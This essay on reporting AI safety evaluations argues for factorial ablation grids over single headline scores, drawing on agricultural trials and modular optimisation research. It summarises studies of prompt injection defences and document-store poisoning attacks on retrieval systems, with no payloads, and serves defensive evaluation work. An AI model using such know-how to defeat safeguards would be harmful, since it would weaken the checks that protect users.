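# Component Ablation Grids or One Headline Score: How AI Safety Evaluations Should Report Results

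## Scores, components and interactions

An AI safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something its developers don't want it to do, such as helping to build a weapon or obeying a command that an attacker planted in a web page. The system under test usually includes more than a language model. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, add filters that check inputs and outputs, and run it inside a scaffold (some papers say "harness"), the software that feeds the model prompts, gives it tools and combines its outputs. Refusal training and filters are safeguards, measures intended to reduce unsafe behaviour. The model, scaffold and safeguards together form the assembled system, and a component is any part of it that a tester can vary.

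Evaluators often summarise their results in one headline score, usually an average over tasks or benchmarks. In security work, that score tends to be the attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain unsafe behaviour that succeed. Reporting differs in black-box optimisation, where algorithms search for good solutions by trying inputs and observing only the outputs. Researchers in that field often test many combinations of an algorithm's parts and publish how the parts affect one another. Whether AI safety reports should do the same depends partly on what a single number leaves out, which a system with two safeguards is enough to show.

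### Two safeguards, four tests

Suppose a chatbot has two safeguards. Safeguard A is refusal training. Safeguard B is an output filter, a second program that reads each answer and blocks the ones it classifies as unsafe. A tester sends the chatbot a fixed set of harmful requests and records the share that get a harmful answer. Each safeguard can be on or off, so there are four versions to test. The rates below are invented examples for three such chatbots.

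| Invented unsafe-response rates | Neither | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Case 2 | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Case 3 | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

All three developers ship the version with both safeguards on and report a headline score of 5%. A customer who will run exactly that version against exactly those requests needs only that score. But if an attacker finds a phrasing that defeats A completely, the rate rises to 10% in case 1, stays at 5% in case 2, and returns to 20% in case 3, where B never had any effect. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, makes the general point that a headline number shows how a bundle of changes performs against a baseline, but not which part of the bundle caused the difference.

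Each row of the table is an ablation grid, which tests every combination of the chosen components' settings. Statisticians call this a full factorial design. Each combination is a cell. Two on-off components make four cells, but ten make 1,024. Researchers therefore sometimes run a fractional design, which tests only a subset of the cells, chosen so that they can still estimate the effects of most interest.

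Leave-one-out ablation is far more common and requires fewer tests. It starts from the full system, removes one component at a time, and measures the change. With two safeguards, it uses three of the four cells and skips the one with neither. The method works in case 3, where removing A raises the rate from 5% to 20% and removing B changes nothing, so the tester correctly concludes that B is idle. It fails in case 2, where removing A changes nothing because B still catches everything A would have caught, and vice versa. Both safeguards look useless, but switching both off would quadruple the rate.

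When safeguards are added one at a time to the bare system, which Krishnamachari calls add-one-in ablation, the credit each receives can depend on the order. In case 2, whichever safeguard is added first gets credit for the whole 15-point drop, and the other gets none. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study of a coding agent with four optional components, avoids both adding and removing components one at a time, on the grounds that neither method can separate the effect a component has alone from the effect it has only in combination with others.

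Evaluations of AI safeguards usually credit components by removing or isolating them. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows commands contained in text it reads. Sixteen of the 19 evaluations did this, and they list only one that tested all subsets of its layers. The sample came from keyword searches, so the exact proportion is only a rough guide, but the imbalance is large.

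The same paper shows that a grid still needs a definition of "off." Its test system was a gateway that screens an AI agent's tool calls, with one stage that rules on borderline inputs. Switching that stage off changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on what the gateway then did with the inputs the stage would have received. When the stage was left in place but forced to return a constant verdict, at most 152 decisions could change. The result in any cell marked "without component A" therefore depends on what replaces A, and a report has to state that choice.

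### Main effects and the interaction formula

The main effect of a component is the change it causes, averaged over the settings of the others. In case 1, A lowers the rate by 10 points when B is off (20% to 10%) and by 5 points when B is on (10% to 5%), so its main effect is −7.5 points. In case 2, A lowers the rate by 15 points when B is off and by nothing when B is on, which also averages to −7.5. B has the same effects as A in each case, so the two cases share both main effects as well as a headline score, even though in case 2 each safeguard adds nothing when the other is on.

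What separates them is the interaction, the amount by which one component's effect changes when another component's setting changes. Write p₁₁ for the rate with both safeguards, p₁₀ for A only, p₀₁ for B only and p₀₀ for neither. The interaction is a difference of differences:

interaction = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀) = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

The first bracket is A's effect with B on, and the second is A's effect with B off. Swapping A and B gives the same result. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses the same expression for patients who receive both drugs, one or neither. Some authors halve it, following a convention that Yates (1935) adopted for agricultural trials in *Complex Experiments*. Two reports can therefore give figures that differ by a factor of two for the same data.

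| | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Interaction in points | Interaction as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | −7.5 | −7.5 | +5 | 1 |
| Case 2 | −7.5 | −7.5 | +15 | 4 |
| Case 3 | −15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A useful safeguard lowers the unsafe-response rate, so its effect is negative. A positive interaction therefore means that two safeguards together reduce the rate by less than the sum of their separate reductions, and a negative interaction means that they reduce it by more. If the evaluator reports the share of safe responses instead, all of these signs are reversed.

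Three components also have a three-way interaction, which is the change in a two-way interaction when the third component's setting changes. More components add higher-order interactions. Optimisation researchers often summarise all these effects with functional ANOVA, which divides the variance in performance among single components, pairs, triples and larger groups.

Full grids of safeguards are rare, but the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports one. It tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules from a document store into which an attacker had slipped false documents. The system had three safeguards: a filter that trusts only documents on a registered list, a check on the system's graph of extracted facts, and a final check that withholds any answer its cited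 evidence does not confirm. The thesis tested all eight on/off combinations of these safeguards, three times each. With all three on, the attack success rate was zero.

In the cell with the zero, which would make an excellent headline score, the system answered only 16.7% of the attacked questions correctly, against 42.1% with no safeguards, because the final check withheld most answers, right and wrong alike. With the document filter alone, accuracy was 85.7%. The filter raised accuracy by 43.5 points on its own but by 14.8 points with the final check running, an interaction of −28.7 points. (Higher accuracy is better, so the minus sign here marks a loss.) A leave-one-out test on the full system would have shown a gain of 9.7 points from the filter. The thesis covers one system, one model and 72 attacked questions in this grid, so the sizes of these effects may not transfer, but they are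 well beyond the noise, since the undefended system's accuracy ranged from 38.9% to 47.2% across three repeats.

### Points or ratios

Case 1 has an interaction of +5 percentage points, because A removes 10 points without B and only 5 with it. Yet A halves the rate both times. On the ratio scale, which compares rates by division, the interaction is

(p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

and a value of 1 means none. Case 1 gives (5 × 20) / (10 × 10) = 1. The same four numbers contain an interaction on the additive scale and no interaction on the ratio scale, and both calculations are correct.

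The two scales correspond to different assumptions about how safeguards combine. If A stops half of all unsafe responses and B, failing independently of A, stops half of the rest, the unsafe response rate is 5%, as in case 1. On the additive scale, each safeguard is assumed to remove 10 points regardless of the other, which would bring the rate to zero. Yates attributed this assumption to the statistician: "the additive law has been provisionally imposed by the statistician". It suited crop yields well enough. For filters in a row, the ratio scale seems the more natural starting point, though real filters may not fail independently.

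Interactions can also be measured on other scales. On the odds-ratio scale, which logistic regression uses for yes-or-no outcomes, case 1 has a slight interaction of about 1.07, where 1 would mean none. A treatment's effect can also be the same across groups on the additive scale but differ on the multiplicative scale. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which a treatment moves one group from 5 to 10 and another from 15 to 20. Both groups gain 5, but the first doubles and the second rises by a third.

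*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports a full grid for three safeguards on a customer-support chatbot. For the first two, the attack success rate was 71.4% with neither, 44.2% and 51.8% with one each, and 31.5% with both. That is an interaction of +6.9 points, or 0.98 as a ratio, which is roughly the same as case 1. The paper concludes that the three safeguards together achieve more than the sum of their individual contributions. This is wrong on the additive scale, which is the scale "sum" implies. The separate reductions add up to 79.6 points, more than the 71.4 there were to remove, and the full system removed 60.1. The claim does hold for ratios, since multiplying the three separate effects predicts a rate of about 17% and the measured rate was 11.3%.

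In He's grid, the direction of the interaction depends on whether the document filter's effect is measured in points or as a ratio. The filter adds 14.8 points of accuracy with the final check on and 43.5 with it off. But it multiplies accuracy by 4.2 with the check on and by 2.0 with it off, because accuracy with the check on starts at only 4.6%. A reader could fairly say either that the final check weakens the filter or that it strengthens it.

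Can a pair of safeguards be free of interaction on both scales? Only if one of them does nothing. Setting the additive interaction to 0 and the ratio interaction to 1 at the same time reduces to

(p₁₀ − p₀₀) × (p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0

so either A or B must leave the rate where it was. Case 3 is the example. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide to medical statistics, gives the matching rule for two causes of the same outcome: the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale. For two safeguards that both work, then, "they do not interact" is an incomplete sentence until the author names the scale.

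Some interactions remain whatever scale is chosen. The genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (2026) describes the simplest kind, which occurs when a factor raises an outcome in one environment and lowers it in another. Stretching or squeezing the scale cannot turn a rise into a fall. A filter would show this kind of interaction if it lowered the unsafe-response rate by itself but raised it alongside another safeguard.

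For everything else, the choice of scale should depend on the decision being made. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* notes that public health guidelines suggest reporting both scales, and that researchers consider the additive one more relevant to prevention because it helps to decide where to intervene. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to pay for B in case 1. Per thousand harmful requests, B prevents 100 unsafe responses if A is absent and 50 if A is present, a difference that "B halves the rate" leaves out. A report can easily avoid choosing between scales by printing every cell of the grid, which takes four numbers for two safeguards. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guideline for medical research, describes a layout that shows separate and joint effects side by side so that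 readers can assess either type of interaction.

### What averaging does

Headline scores usually average over models or benchmarks as well, and main effects are averages by definition. In another invented example, a filter lowers the unsafe-response rate by 10 points on one model and raises it by 10 points on a second. The average effect is zero, so a reader would conclude that the filter makes no difference, which is false for both models. The filter interacts with the choice of model as it could with any other component, and averaging hides that interaction.

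*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports such a reversal. Under the same scaffold, one model's score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell by 16.8 points while another's rose by 18.8. The mean change for those two models is +1.0.

Averaging over benchmarks carries the same risk. A safeguard could reduce harmful answers on a weapons benchmark and increase them on a self-harm benchmark while the combined score barely changes. The combined score also depends on the mix of questions, so adding more weapons questions would make the safeguard look better even if the chatbot stayed the same. Krishnamachari advises against averaging across conditions that matter to the reader, and recommends either showing them separately or fitting a statistical model that estimates the interaction. An average is still useful when the effects all go in the same direction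 and the mix resembles real use, but readers need a way to check both.

### Where factorial experiments come from

Agricultural researchers faced all of these problems when testing fertilisers. Yates traces the idea of testing every combination to an 1852 barley experiment at Rothamsted, a research station in England. Experimenters applied mineral fertilisers in strips along the field and nitrogen treatments in strips at right angles, so every combination occurred somewhere. Nearly the whole field provided evidence on whether potash helped. In the station's older wheat experiment, evidence for the effect of any one mineral came mostly from a single pair of plots.

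The statistician Ronald Fisher developed the layout into a method. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, called the common maxim that an experimenter should investigate one question at a time "wholly mistaken". Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, also credits Fisher with developing the idea of interaction in factorial experiments. Yates got the name "factorial" from Fisher too; the earlier term was "complex experiments".

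Yates gave two reasons for preferring factorial experiments. He illustrated one with a story about two researchers, the first testing fertilisers on what seems to be the best variety of a crop and the second comparing varieties. After three years the second announces that a different variety is much better, which calls the fertiliser results into question. The first researcher can reply that the new variety will probably respond in the same way, but has no experimental proof of it, and can add that the variety trials used the wrong fertiliser. An AI developer who tested an output filter on last year's model and then replaced the model is in much the same position.

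The other reason to use a grid is that every plot counts towards the estimates for both fertiliser and variety. If the two do not interact, the experimenter loses nothing and gets more precise answers to both questions. If they do interact, the estimate for the chosen variety is less precise than a dedicated trial would have given, but the experimenter avoids a false conclusion.

Yates's worked example was a field of peas, with total yields over six plots of 317.3 pounds with no fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash and 19.6 with it. Potash reduced the yield by 9.8 pounds without nitrogen and 38.0 with it. An experimenter who tested nitrogen only on land that already had potash, and potash only on land that already had nitrogen, would be running a leave-one-out ablation. The experimenter would correctly reject potash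 but would also conclude that nitrogen hardly mattered, which Yates called "a seriously erroneous judgment" if the interaction was real. In this field the interaction was not statistically significant, and Yates recommended the average effects as the best estimates unless a series of experiments showed the interaction consistently.

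## How black-box optimisation separates an algorithm's components

Yates had to wait for a harvest to compare four fertiliser treatments. Researchers in black-box optimisation run the same kind of experiment on a computer, so their ablation grids can hold hundreds or thousands of cells.

In a typical black-box problem, an engineer has a simulator that takes 30 measurements of a car chassis and returns a single score for the design's quality. An optimisation algorithm proposes 30 measurements, receives the score, and uses the results so far to compute its next proposal. Each run of the simulator is called a function evaluation, and the algorithm's budget is the number of evaluations it may use in one optimisation run.

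Real simulators are slow, so researchers usually compare algorithms on artificial functions whose best value they already know. The standard set is BBOB (Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking), which has 24 functions. One is the sphere function, a smooth bowl whose bottom almost any method finds. Another is the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in dimples, where a method that only moves downhill gets stuck. Researchers call functions with many such traps multimodal. Researchers can set a function's number of inputs, called its dimension, and shift or rotate the function to produce different instances. An algorithm's error on an instance is the gap between the best value it found and the optimum.

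### CMA-ES and differential evolution

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) searches with a cloud of random points. The cloud has a centre m, an overall size σ and a shape, which a covariance matrix C describes. Each candidate solution is x = m + σy, where y is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution with covariance C. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. It draws a batch of candidates.
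2. It evaluates and ranks them.
3. It moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. It enlarges the cloud if recent moves of the centre were longer than chance would produce, and shrinks it if they were shorter.
5. It stretches the cloud along directions that recently led to better values.

In a long, narrow valley, the cloud gradually turns into a long, narrow ellipse that points along the valley.

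Differential evolution keeps a population of solutions and builds each new candidate from them. It takes one solution as a base, adds a scaled difference between two others, and mixes the result with an existing solution. If the candidate is better than that existing solution, it replaces it. As the population gathers around a good region, the differences between solutions shrink, so the steps get smaller.

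Researchers have modified both algorithms in many ways. Data from the BBOB workshops alone include more than 50 variants of CMA-ES, and many have their own code, which makes them hard to compare fairly. A modular framework puts the modifications into one program. Each step of the algorithm becomes a component, or "module", with several interchangeable options. Researchers can switch one component without breaking the rest, which may not be true of the parts of an AI system.

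### Testing an idea against the default version

Researchers usually test a new component by adding it to the default version of an algorithm and checking whether the score improves. In *Tuning as a Means of Assessing the Benefits of New Ideas*, de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2021) object that this measures the idea in isolation and misses its interplay with other components. They propose running an automatic tuner twice, first to find the best combination of existing components and then to repeat the search with the new component included. The researcher compares the winning combinations as well as their scores.

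They tried this with five new rules for adjusting the size of the CMA-ES cloud. On the very rugged BBOB function 23, the "median success rule" did best when they tested one change at a time, cutting the performance measure from 34,433 to 11,060 (lower is better). When the tuner could vary everything, only one of its 20 best configurations used that rule, while 14 used another new rule, the "population success rule". These configurations also used different recombination weights, which set how much the better points count when the centre moves. The best of them improved on the best configuration without the new rules by 17.1%. A researcher who had tried the new rules only in the default version would have chosen the median success rule instead.

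However, tuning can miss the best combination. On function 12, adding the new rules to the tuner's options worsened its best result, raising the cost from 1,159 to 1,480. Extra options can't make the best available combination worse, so the difference must come from noise and the tuner's limited search. Tuning also shows only which options appear in the winning combinations, and doesn't estimate the size of interactions between them.

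### A grid of 324 variants

*Quantifying Individual and Joint Module Impact in Modular Optimization Frameworks* (Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues, 2024) uses full grids to measure the interactions between components. Its grid for CMA-ES covers six components.

| Component | What it controls | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Base sampler | Source of the random numbers | Gaussian, Sobol, Halton |
| Elitism | Whether the best points survive into the next round | Off, on |
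| Local restart | What happens when the search stalls | Off, IPOP, BIPOP |
| Mirrored sampling | Whether each new point comes with its mirror image | Off, mirrored, mirrored pairwise |
| Recombination weights | How much the better points count when the centre moves | Default, equal, steeply falling |
| Step-size adaptation | The rule for changing the size of the cloud | CSA, PSR |

That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 324 variants, and each is a cell in the grid. The grid for differential evolution has seven components and 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 576 variants.

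Each variant ran ten times on five instances of each of the 24 functions. This gives 324 × 24 × 5 × 10 = 388,800 CMA-ES runs and 691,200 differential evolution runs in each dimension. The study used dimensions 5 and 30, so the two grids together contain 2,160,000 runs. Comparing budgets of 100, 500 and 1,500 evaluations per dimension required no extra runs, because each run supplies the error at all three points.

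In dimension 5, the largest budget is 7,500 evaluations, so the CMA-ES grid alone needed about 2.9 billion. That many are feasible when each evaluation is a short formula, which is never the case for an AI system. Nikolikj and colleagues took the data from an earlier study's public repository instead of running the evaluations themselves.

They then reduced the data to one number per variant by taking the median error of the ten runs, converting it to a logarithm, and averaging the result over all 120 instances. Because of the logarithm, interactions are measured on a ratio scale. The averaging makes every cell of the grid a headline score, so the analysis can show that two components interact with each other, but not that a component helps on one function and hurts on another.

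### Dividing up the variance

Functional ANOVA splits the variance V of the 324 scores as follows:

V = (V₁ + … + V₆) + (V₁₂ + V₁₃ + …) + (V₁₂₃ + …) + …

V₁ is the variance of the average scores for each option of component 1, where each average covers all the variants that share that option. For V₁₂, the averages are for each combination of options of components 1 and 2, and V₁₂ is the variance of what is left after subtracting what the two separate effects would predict. Triples work the same way, after subtracting the single and pairwise effects. Dividing each term by V gives its share.

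The invented chatbots with two safeguards show how to read these shares. The table below adds case 4, in which each safeguard works only when the other is on.

| Invented unsafe-response rates | Neither | A only | B only | A and B | Share of A | Share of B | Share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| Case 2 | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
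| Case 3 | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Case 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In case 2 either safeguard is enough by itself, and in case 4 both are necessary. These are opposite situations for anyone deciding what to switch off, but their variance shares are identical because the shares don't show whether an interaction is positive or negative. Even when the two safeguards are completely redundant, their interaction accounts for only a third of the variance.

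With a full grid, a researcher could calculate all of this directly from averages. Nikolikj and colleagues instead trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that each predict a variant's score from its options. Each tree splits the variants by questions such as "is elitism on?" until every final group, or leaf, contains variants with similar scores. The tree's prediction for a variant is the average score in its leaf. To estimate the mean score with elitism on, the method averages the predictions of all leaves that can include variants with elitism on, weighting each leaf by the fraction of possible variants it covers. It repeats this for each option and combination of options, and averages the results over the trees.

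The calculation is exact for the forest, so any error comes from the forest's fit to the data. The method is more complex than 324 cells require, but it becomes useful when many cells are empty, because the trees also predict results for combinations that nobody has run.

### How much the interactions explain

The table below gives the results for both algorithms. Nikolikj and colleagues attribute what remains after triples, shown in the last column, to combinations of four or more components.

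| Algorithm | Dimension | Evaluations per dimension | Single components | Pairs | Triples | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 5 | 100 | 41.6% | 37.7% | 16.2% | 4.5% |
| CMA-ES | 5 | 500 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| CMA-ES | 5 | 1,500 | 43.9% | 34.9% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| CMA-ES | 30 | 100 | 60.3% | 26.7% | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| CMA-ES | 30 | 500 | 51.2% | 30.4% | 13.7% | 4.7% |
| CMA-ES | 30 | 1,500 | 54.3% | 29.0% | 12.4% | 4.3% |
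| Differential evolution | 5 | 100 | 80.9% | 13.1% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Differential evolution | 5 | 500 | 67.7% | 20.4% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Differential evolution | 5 | 1,500 | 40.3% | 34.0% | 18.2% | 7.6% |
| Differential evolution | 30 | 100 | 68.8% | 19.3% | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| Differential evolution | 30 | 500 | 55.9% | 26.1% | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| Differential evolution | 30 | 1,500 | 42.1% | 32.6% | 16.4% | 9.0% |

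For CMA-ES in dimension 5, single components explain less than half of the variance in performance between variants at every budget, so a list of main effects would leave out most of it. At the smallest budget, single components explain 41.6% of the variance, interactions between pairs explain 37.7%, and interactions among triples explain 16.2%.

Most of the interaction comes from a few combinations. At the middle budget, mirrored sampling and recombination weights each explain roughly 15% of the variance alone, and their interaction explains another 15.3%. Elitism explains little alone, but its interaction with mirrored sampling adds 9.2% and with the weights 6.8%. These three of the 15 pairs account for 31.3 of the 38.9 points in the pairs column. The three-way interaction among the same components accounts for about half of the triples column. Screening the components one at a time and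 keeping only the strong ones would have dropped elitism and missed its interactions.

de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2026), in *The Modular CMA-ES*, describe a mechanism that probably explains part of the largest interaction. When a point and its mirror image both enter the weighted average, they partly cancel, so the centre moves less. The default step-size rule responds to short moves by shrinking the cloud, and the search can stop too early. The "mirrored pairwise" option uses only the better point of each pair in order to counteract this. So the effect of mirroring depends on how the algorithm weights and combines its points, which is an interaction that an engineer could have predicted from the code. The grid adds an estimate of how much it matters.

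### Why the shares depend on the experiment

A share describes a particular set of variants, functions and budgets, and changing any of these can change the ranking.

A component's share of the variance in performance depends on which options are tested. In dimension 30, the base sampler explains about half of the variance in CMA-ES performance, so it looks like the most important part of the algorithm. Nikolikj and colleagues trace this to an instability in one of its three options, the Halton sampler, which favours some search directions when there are many dimensions. Without that option, the sampler's share would probably have fallen sharply and the other components' shares would have risen, even though those components were unchanged.

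A similar problem arises in differential evolution, where the dominant component, population size reduction, explains around 60% of the variance at the lower budgets. Switching it on also replaces the rather small default population with a larger one, which then shrinks. The grid therefore can't separate the benefit of shrinking from the benefit of starting large. *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics* (van Stein, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) used another grid that included population size as a separate component. The best all-round configuration in that grid had the reduction switched off in both dimensions tested.

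The shares also depend on the budget. For differential evolution in dimension 5, the share of single components falls from 80.9% at the smallest budget to 40.3% at the largest. Population size reduction accounts for roughly the whole decline, dropping from about 60% to about 20%. Nikolikj and colleagues conclude that interactions play a bigger role as the budget grows. But shares always add up to 100%, so interactions gain share when one large main effect shrinks, even if their absolute size stays the same.

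Nikolikj and colleagues repeated the analysis for each function separately. On the linear slope, a simple tilted plane, the strongest trio of CMA-ES components explains 81% of the variance in dimension 30 but only 30% in dimension 5. *Exploring Module Interactions in Modular CMA-ES across Problem Classes* (Nikolikj and Eftimov, 2025) covered 324 CMA-ES variants on all 24 functions. It found that the importance of components varies substantially between functions, in patterns that correspond to whether a function is multimodal. Configuring only the components with the highest importance scores matched or beat the best single variant, especially in dimension 30.

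Particle swarm optimisation seems to behave differently. It moves a swarm of points, called particles, through the search space, each pulled towards good positions that it and its neighbours have found. In *Quantifying the Impact of Modules and Their Interactions in the PSO-X Framework*, Camacho-Villalón, Nikolikj and colleagues (2026) tested 1,424 variants ten times on each of 25 functions from another suite, CEC'05, for a total of 356,000 runs per dimension. The same three components dominated almost everywhere. The rule for which particles exchange information, a subject of much research, contributed only marginally, but the grid included just two such rules, so this result may not apply to others. On most of the composite functions, nearly all variants performed about equally well. A component could explain half of the variance on such a function and still make hardly any practical difference,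 which is a good reason to publish the scores along with the shares of variance.

The importance of elitism also depends on how researchers handle the functions. Kostovska, Vermetten and colleagues (2024), in *Using Machine Learning Methods to Assess Module Performance Contribution*, studied grids with the same numbers of variants, one component at a time, and ranked elitism as the most influential component of CMA-ES. In the functional ANOVA for dimension 5, however, elitism alone explains at most about 5% of the variance at the two lower budgets. The methods differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is averaging over the suite. Van Stein and colleagues found that elitism has a clear effect on many functions, helping on some and hurting on others, so averaging would cancel much of it.

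### Shapley values

van Stein and colleagues used a different method to credit components, in a software package called IOHxplainer. Their CMA-ES grid has 15,840 configurations, far more than 324, partly because it also varies numerical settings such as population size. With 24 functions, five instances and five runs each, it needed 9,504,000 runs per dimension. A second grid for differential evolution has 36,288 configurations. For each function, they trained a model to predict a configuration's score from its options, then divided each prediction among the components with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result.

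A configuration's Shapley values, one per component, add up to the difference between its score and the average score over all configurations. To calculate them, the method starts from that average and reveals the configuration's options one component at a time. Each component gets credit for the resulting change in the expected score. That credit depends on the order, as it does when a tester adds safeguards one at a time, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

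Shapley values differ between cases 2 and 4, which functional ANOVA can't distinguish. In case 2, where either safeguard is enough, switching A on has a Shapley value of −5.6 points when B is off and −1.9 when B is on. In case 4, where both are needed, the value is −1.9 when B is off and −5.6 when B is on. Shapley values have a sign and apply to a specific option in a specific configuration, so they can show whether an option helps and in which configurations, while functional ANOVA gives only the size of an effect over the whole grid.

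Functional ANOVA has an advantage over Shapley values when there are more than two components. If the Shapley values of one option are widely scattered, the option is interacting with something, but the scatter doesn't show what. van Stein and colleagues met this problem on BBOB function 7 in dimension 30, where the highest crossover rate in differential evolution had both very positive and very negative values. They suspected an interaction with the crossover method and acknowledged that their analysis covers only the effects of single components. Functional ANOVA, which the IOHxplainer package can in principle also use, would measure the interaction between that pair.

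Summaries of Shapley values can also mislead a designer. In CMA-ES, covariance adaptation, which changes the shape of the search distribution, had a consistently positive effect across the configurations. Yet the best configuration had it switched off in 21 of 50 settings (24 functions and the overall average, each at two dimensionalities). In 16 of those 21, the choice changed the score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The component mattered much more in poor configurations than in the best ones, where it had very little effect. Differential evolution showed the opposite pattern in dimension 5. The choice of base solution had a minor effect across the grid, but changing it in the best all-round configuration lowered the score of 0.57 by 0.16 on average. A developer who intends to ship one configuration would want this kind of figure, which comes from something close to a leave-one-out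 ablation of that configuration.

*The Modular CMA-ES* applies Shapley values to a space far too large for a grid. Its framework has 14 components and 14,859,936 variants, not counting duplicates such as those that differ only in how they update a matrix that never changes. Running each variant 1,200 times, as in the 324-variant grid, would take about 17.8 billion runs per dimension. Instead, de Nobel and colleagues (2026) gave an automatic tuner 50,000 runs for each of the 24 functions, 1.2 million in total, and computed Shapley values from the configurations it tried.

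The step-size rule had a strong influence overall, while a mechanism that steers restarts away from explored regions had little. The results for single functions are more informative. A simplified version of covariance adaptation, which can stretch the cloud along the coordinate axes but not rotate it, helped a lot on an elongated bowl aligned with the axes but did about as badly as no adaptation on a rotated copy of that bowl.

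A tuner saves runs, but it mostly tests promising configurations, so the averages describe the region it explored rather than the whole space. De Nobel and colleagues warn that interactions also influence these averages, so an option that is good in isolation may look harmful.

### Limits, and how common the practice is

Even the large grids are incomplete. Nikolikj and colleagues stopped at combinations of three options because computation time grows exponentially with combination size, and they give no error bars for their shares. Their grid varies options but omits the numerical settings that control how fast CMA-ES adapts, which can change performance considerably. IOHxplainer includes more settings, but its budget of 10,000 evaluations is small for 30 dimensions, so restarts rarely happen and their benefit is probably underestimated. Nobody knows how well artificial functions represent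 real engineering problems. Averaging over the 24 BBOB functions also gives them equal weight, though no user would encounter them equally often.

Most optimisation papers do much less than this. According to van Stein and colleagues, papers that introduce a new method usually explore its capabilities only in a very limited way, often with experiments that favour it to improve the chance of acceptance. Most show that a new component improves a base algorithm on average, in one or a few configurations. Kostovska and colleagues say they studied one component at a time because it reflects "the common practice of proposing algorithmic ideas in isolation", and they describe average performance over a benchmark suite, which is a headline score, as what papers typically report.

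Full analysis of interactions is recent, and few researchers do it. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues reviewed the literature for their 2026 study and found only two earlier papers that measured how much variance in a modular optimisation framework comes from single components and how much from their combinations. Nikolikj led both papers and is also an author of the 2026 study. Optimisation researchers have shown that component ablation grids are feasible and reveal large interactions, but they do not routinely require one for publishing a new algorithm.

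## Three positions on what a safety report should contain

Researchers and benchmark designers disagree about whether AI developers should publish this kind of analysis, and they have recommended three kinds of report. Some want the report to show how a system's components affect one another. Others, including people who build benchmarks for buyers and regulators, want one result for the assembled system. A third group wants a few comparisons, each chosen to test a particular claim, such as the claim that the safeguards work. Few hold any of these positions without qualification. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, has published work that supports two of the three.

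### Report the components and their interactions

In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Gringras argues for detailed reporting because the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another, as happened on the sycophancy test. The average over six models hides this because each of three scaffolds raised it by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Gringras recommends that evaluators publish separate results for every model, benchmark and configuration (here, a choice of scaffold), and that standards prohibit composite safety indices, which combine several benchmarks into one score.

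The post also asks developers to state whether a test's questions were multiple-choice or open-ended, and preferably to print scores for both. On one bias benchmark, the share of safe answers rose from 83% to 99.2% when Gringras asked the same questions in open-ended instead of multiple-choice form. The post traces the concern to a joint exercise in late 2024, in which government-backed testers from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same benchmark on the same model and got different results because their software read the answers differently and set different limits on answer length.

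In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) start from the fact that several companies may contribute to one AI product. For a customer-service chatbot, one company may supply the model, another may host it, and a third may add filters and its own documents. Neumann and Singh call the chain of effects between these components a cascade. They find that auditors mostly test either the model alone or the finished application as a black box. Testing the model alone misses what the other components do to its inputs and outputs, while testing the application can reveal a failure but often not which components caused it.

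One example is a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier detects a mental health crisis, and the model responds as if there were one. The company receives a formal report about ordinary stress, even though each component may have done what its developer intended. The classifier might have passed a test on the employee's sentence alone. A test of the whole chatbot would reveal the unwanted report, but not whether to change the database or the classifier. If different companies run the database and the classifier, they may also disagree about who has to fix the problem.

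A headline score may also stop being valid when one component changes. Gringras argues that safety properties may not transfer between deployment configurations, and a recent Anthropic release shows how that could happen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and when they trigger, a different model can take over the request. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on this fallback model. If Anthropic replaced the fallback, the whole system's attack success rate could change even though the main model stayed the same.

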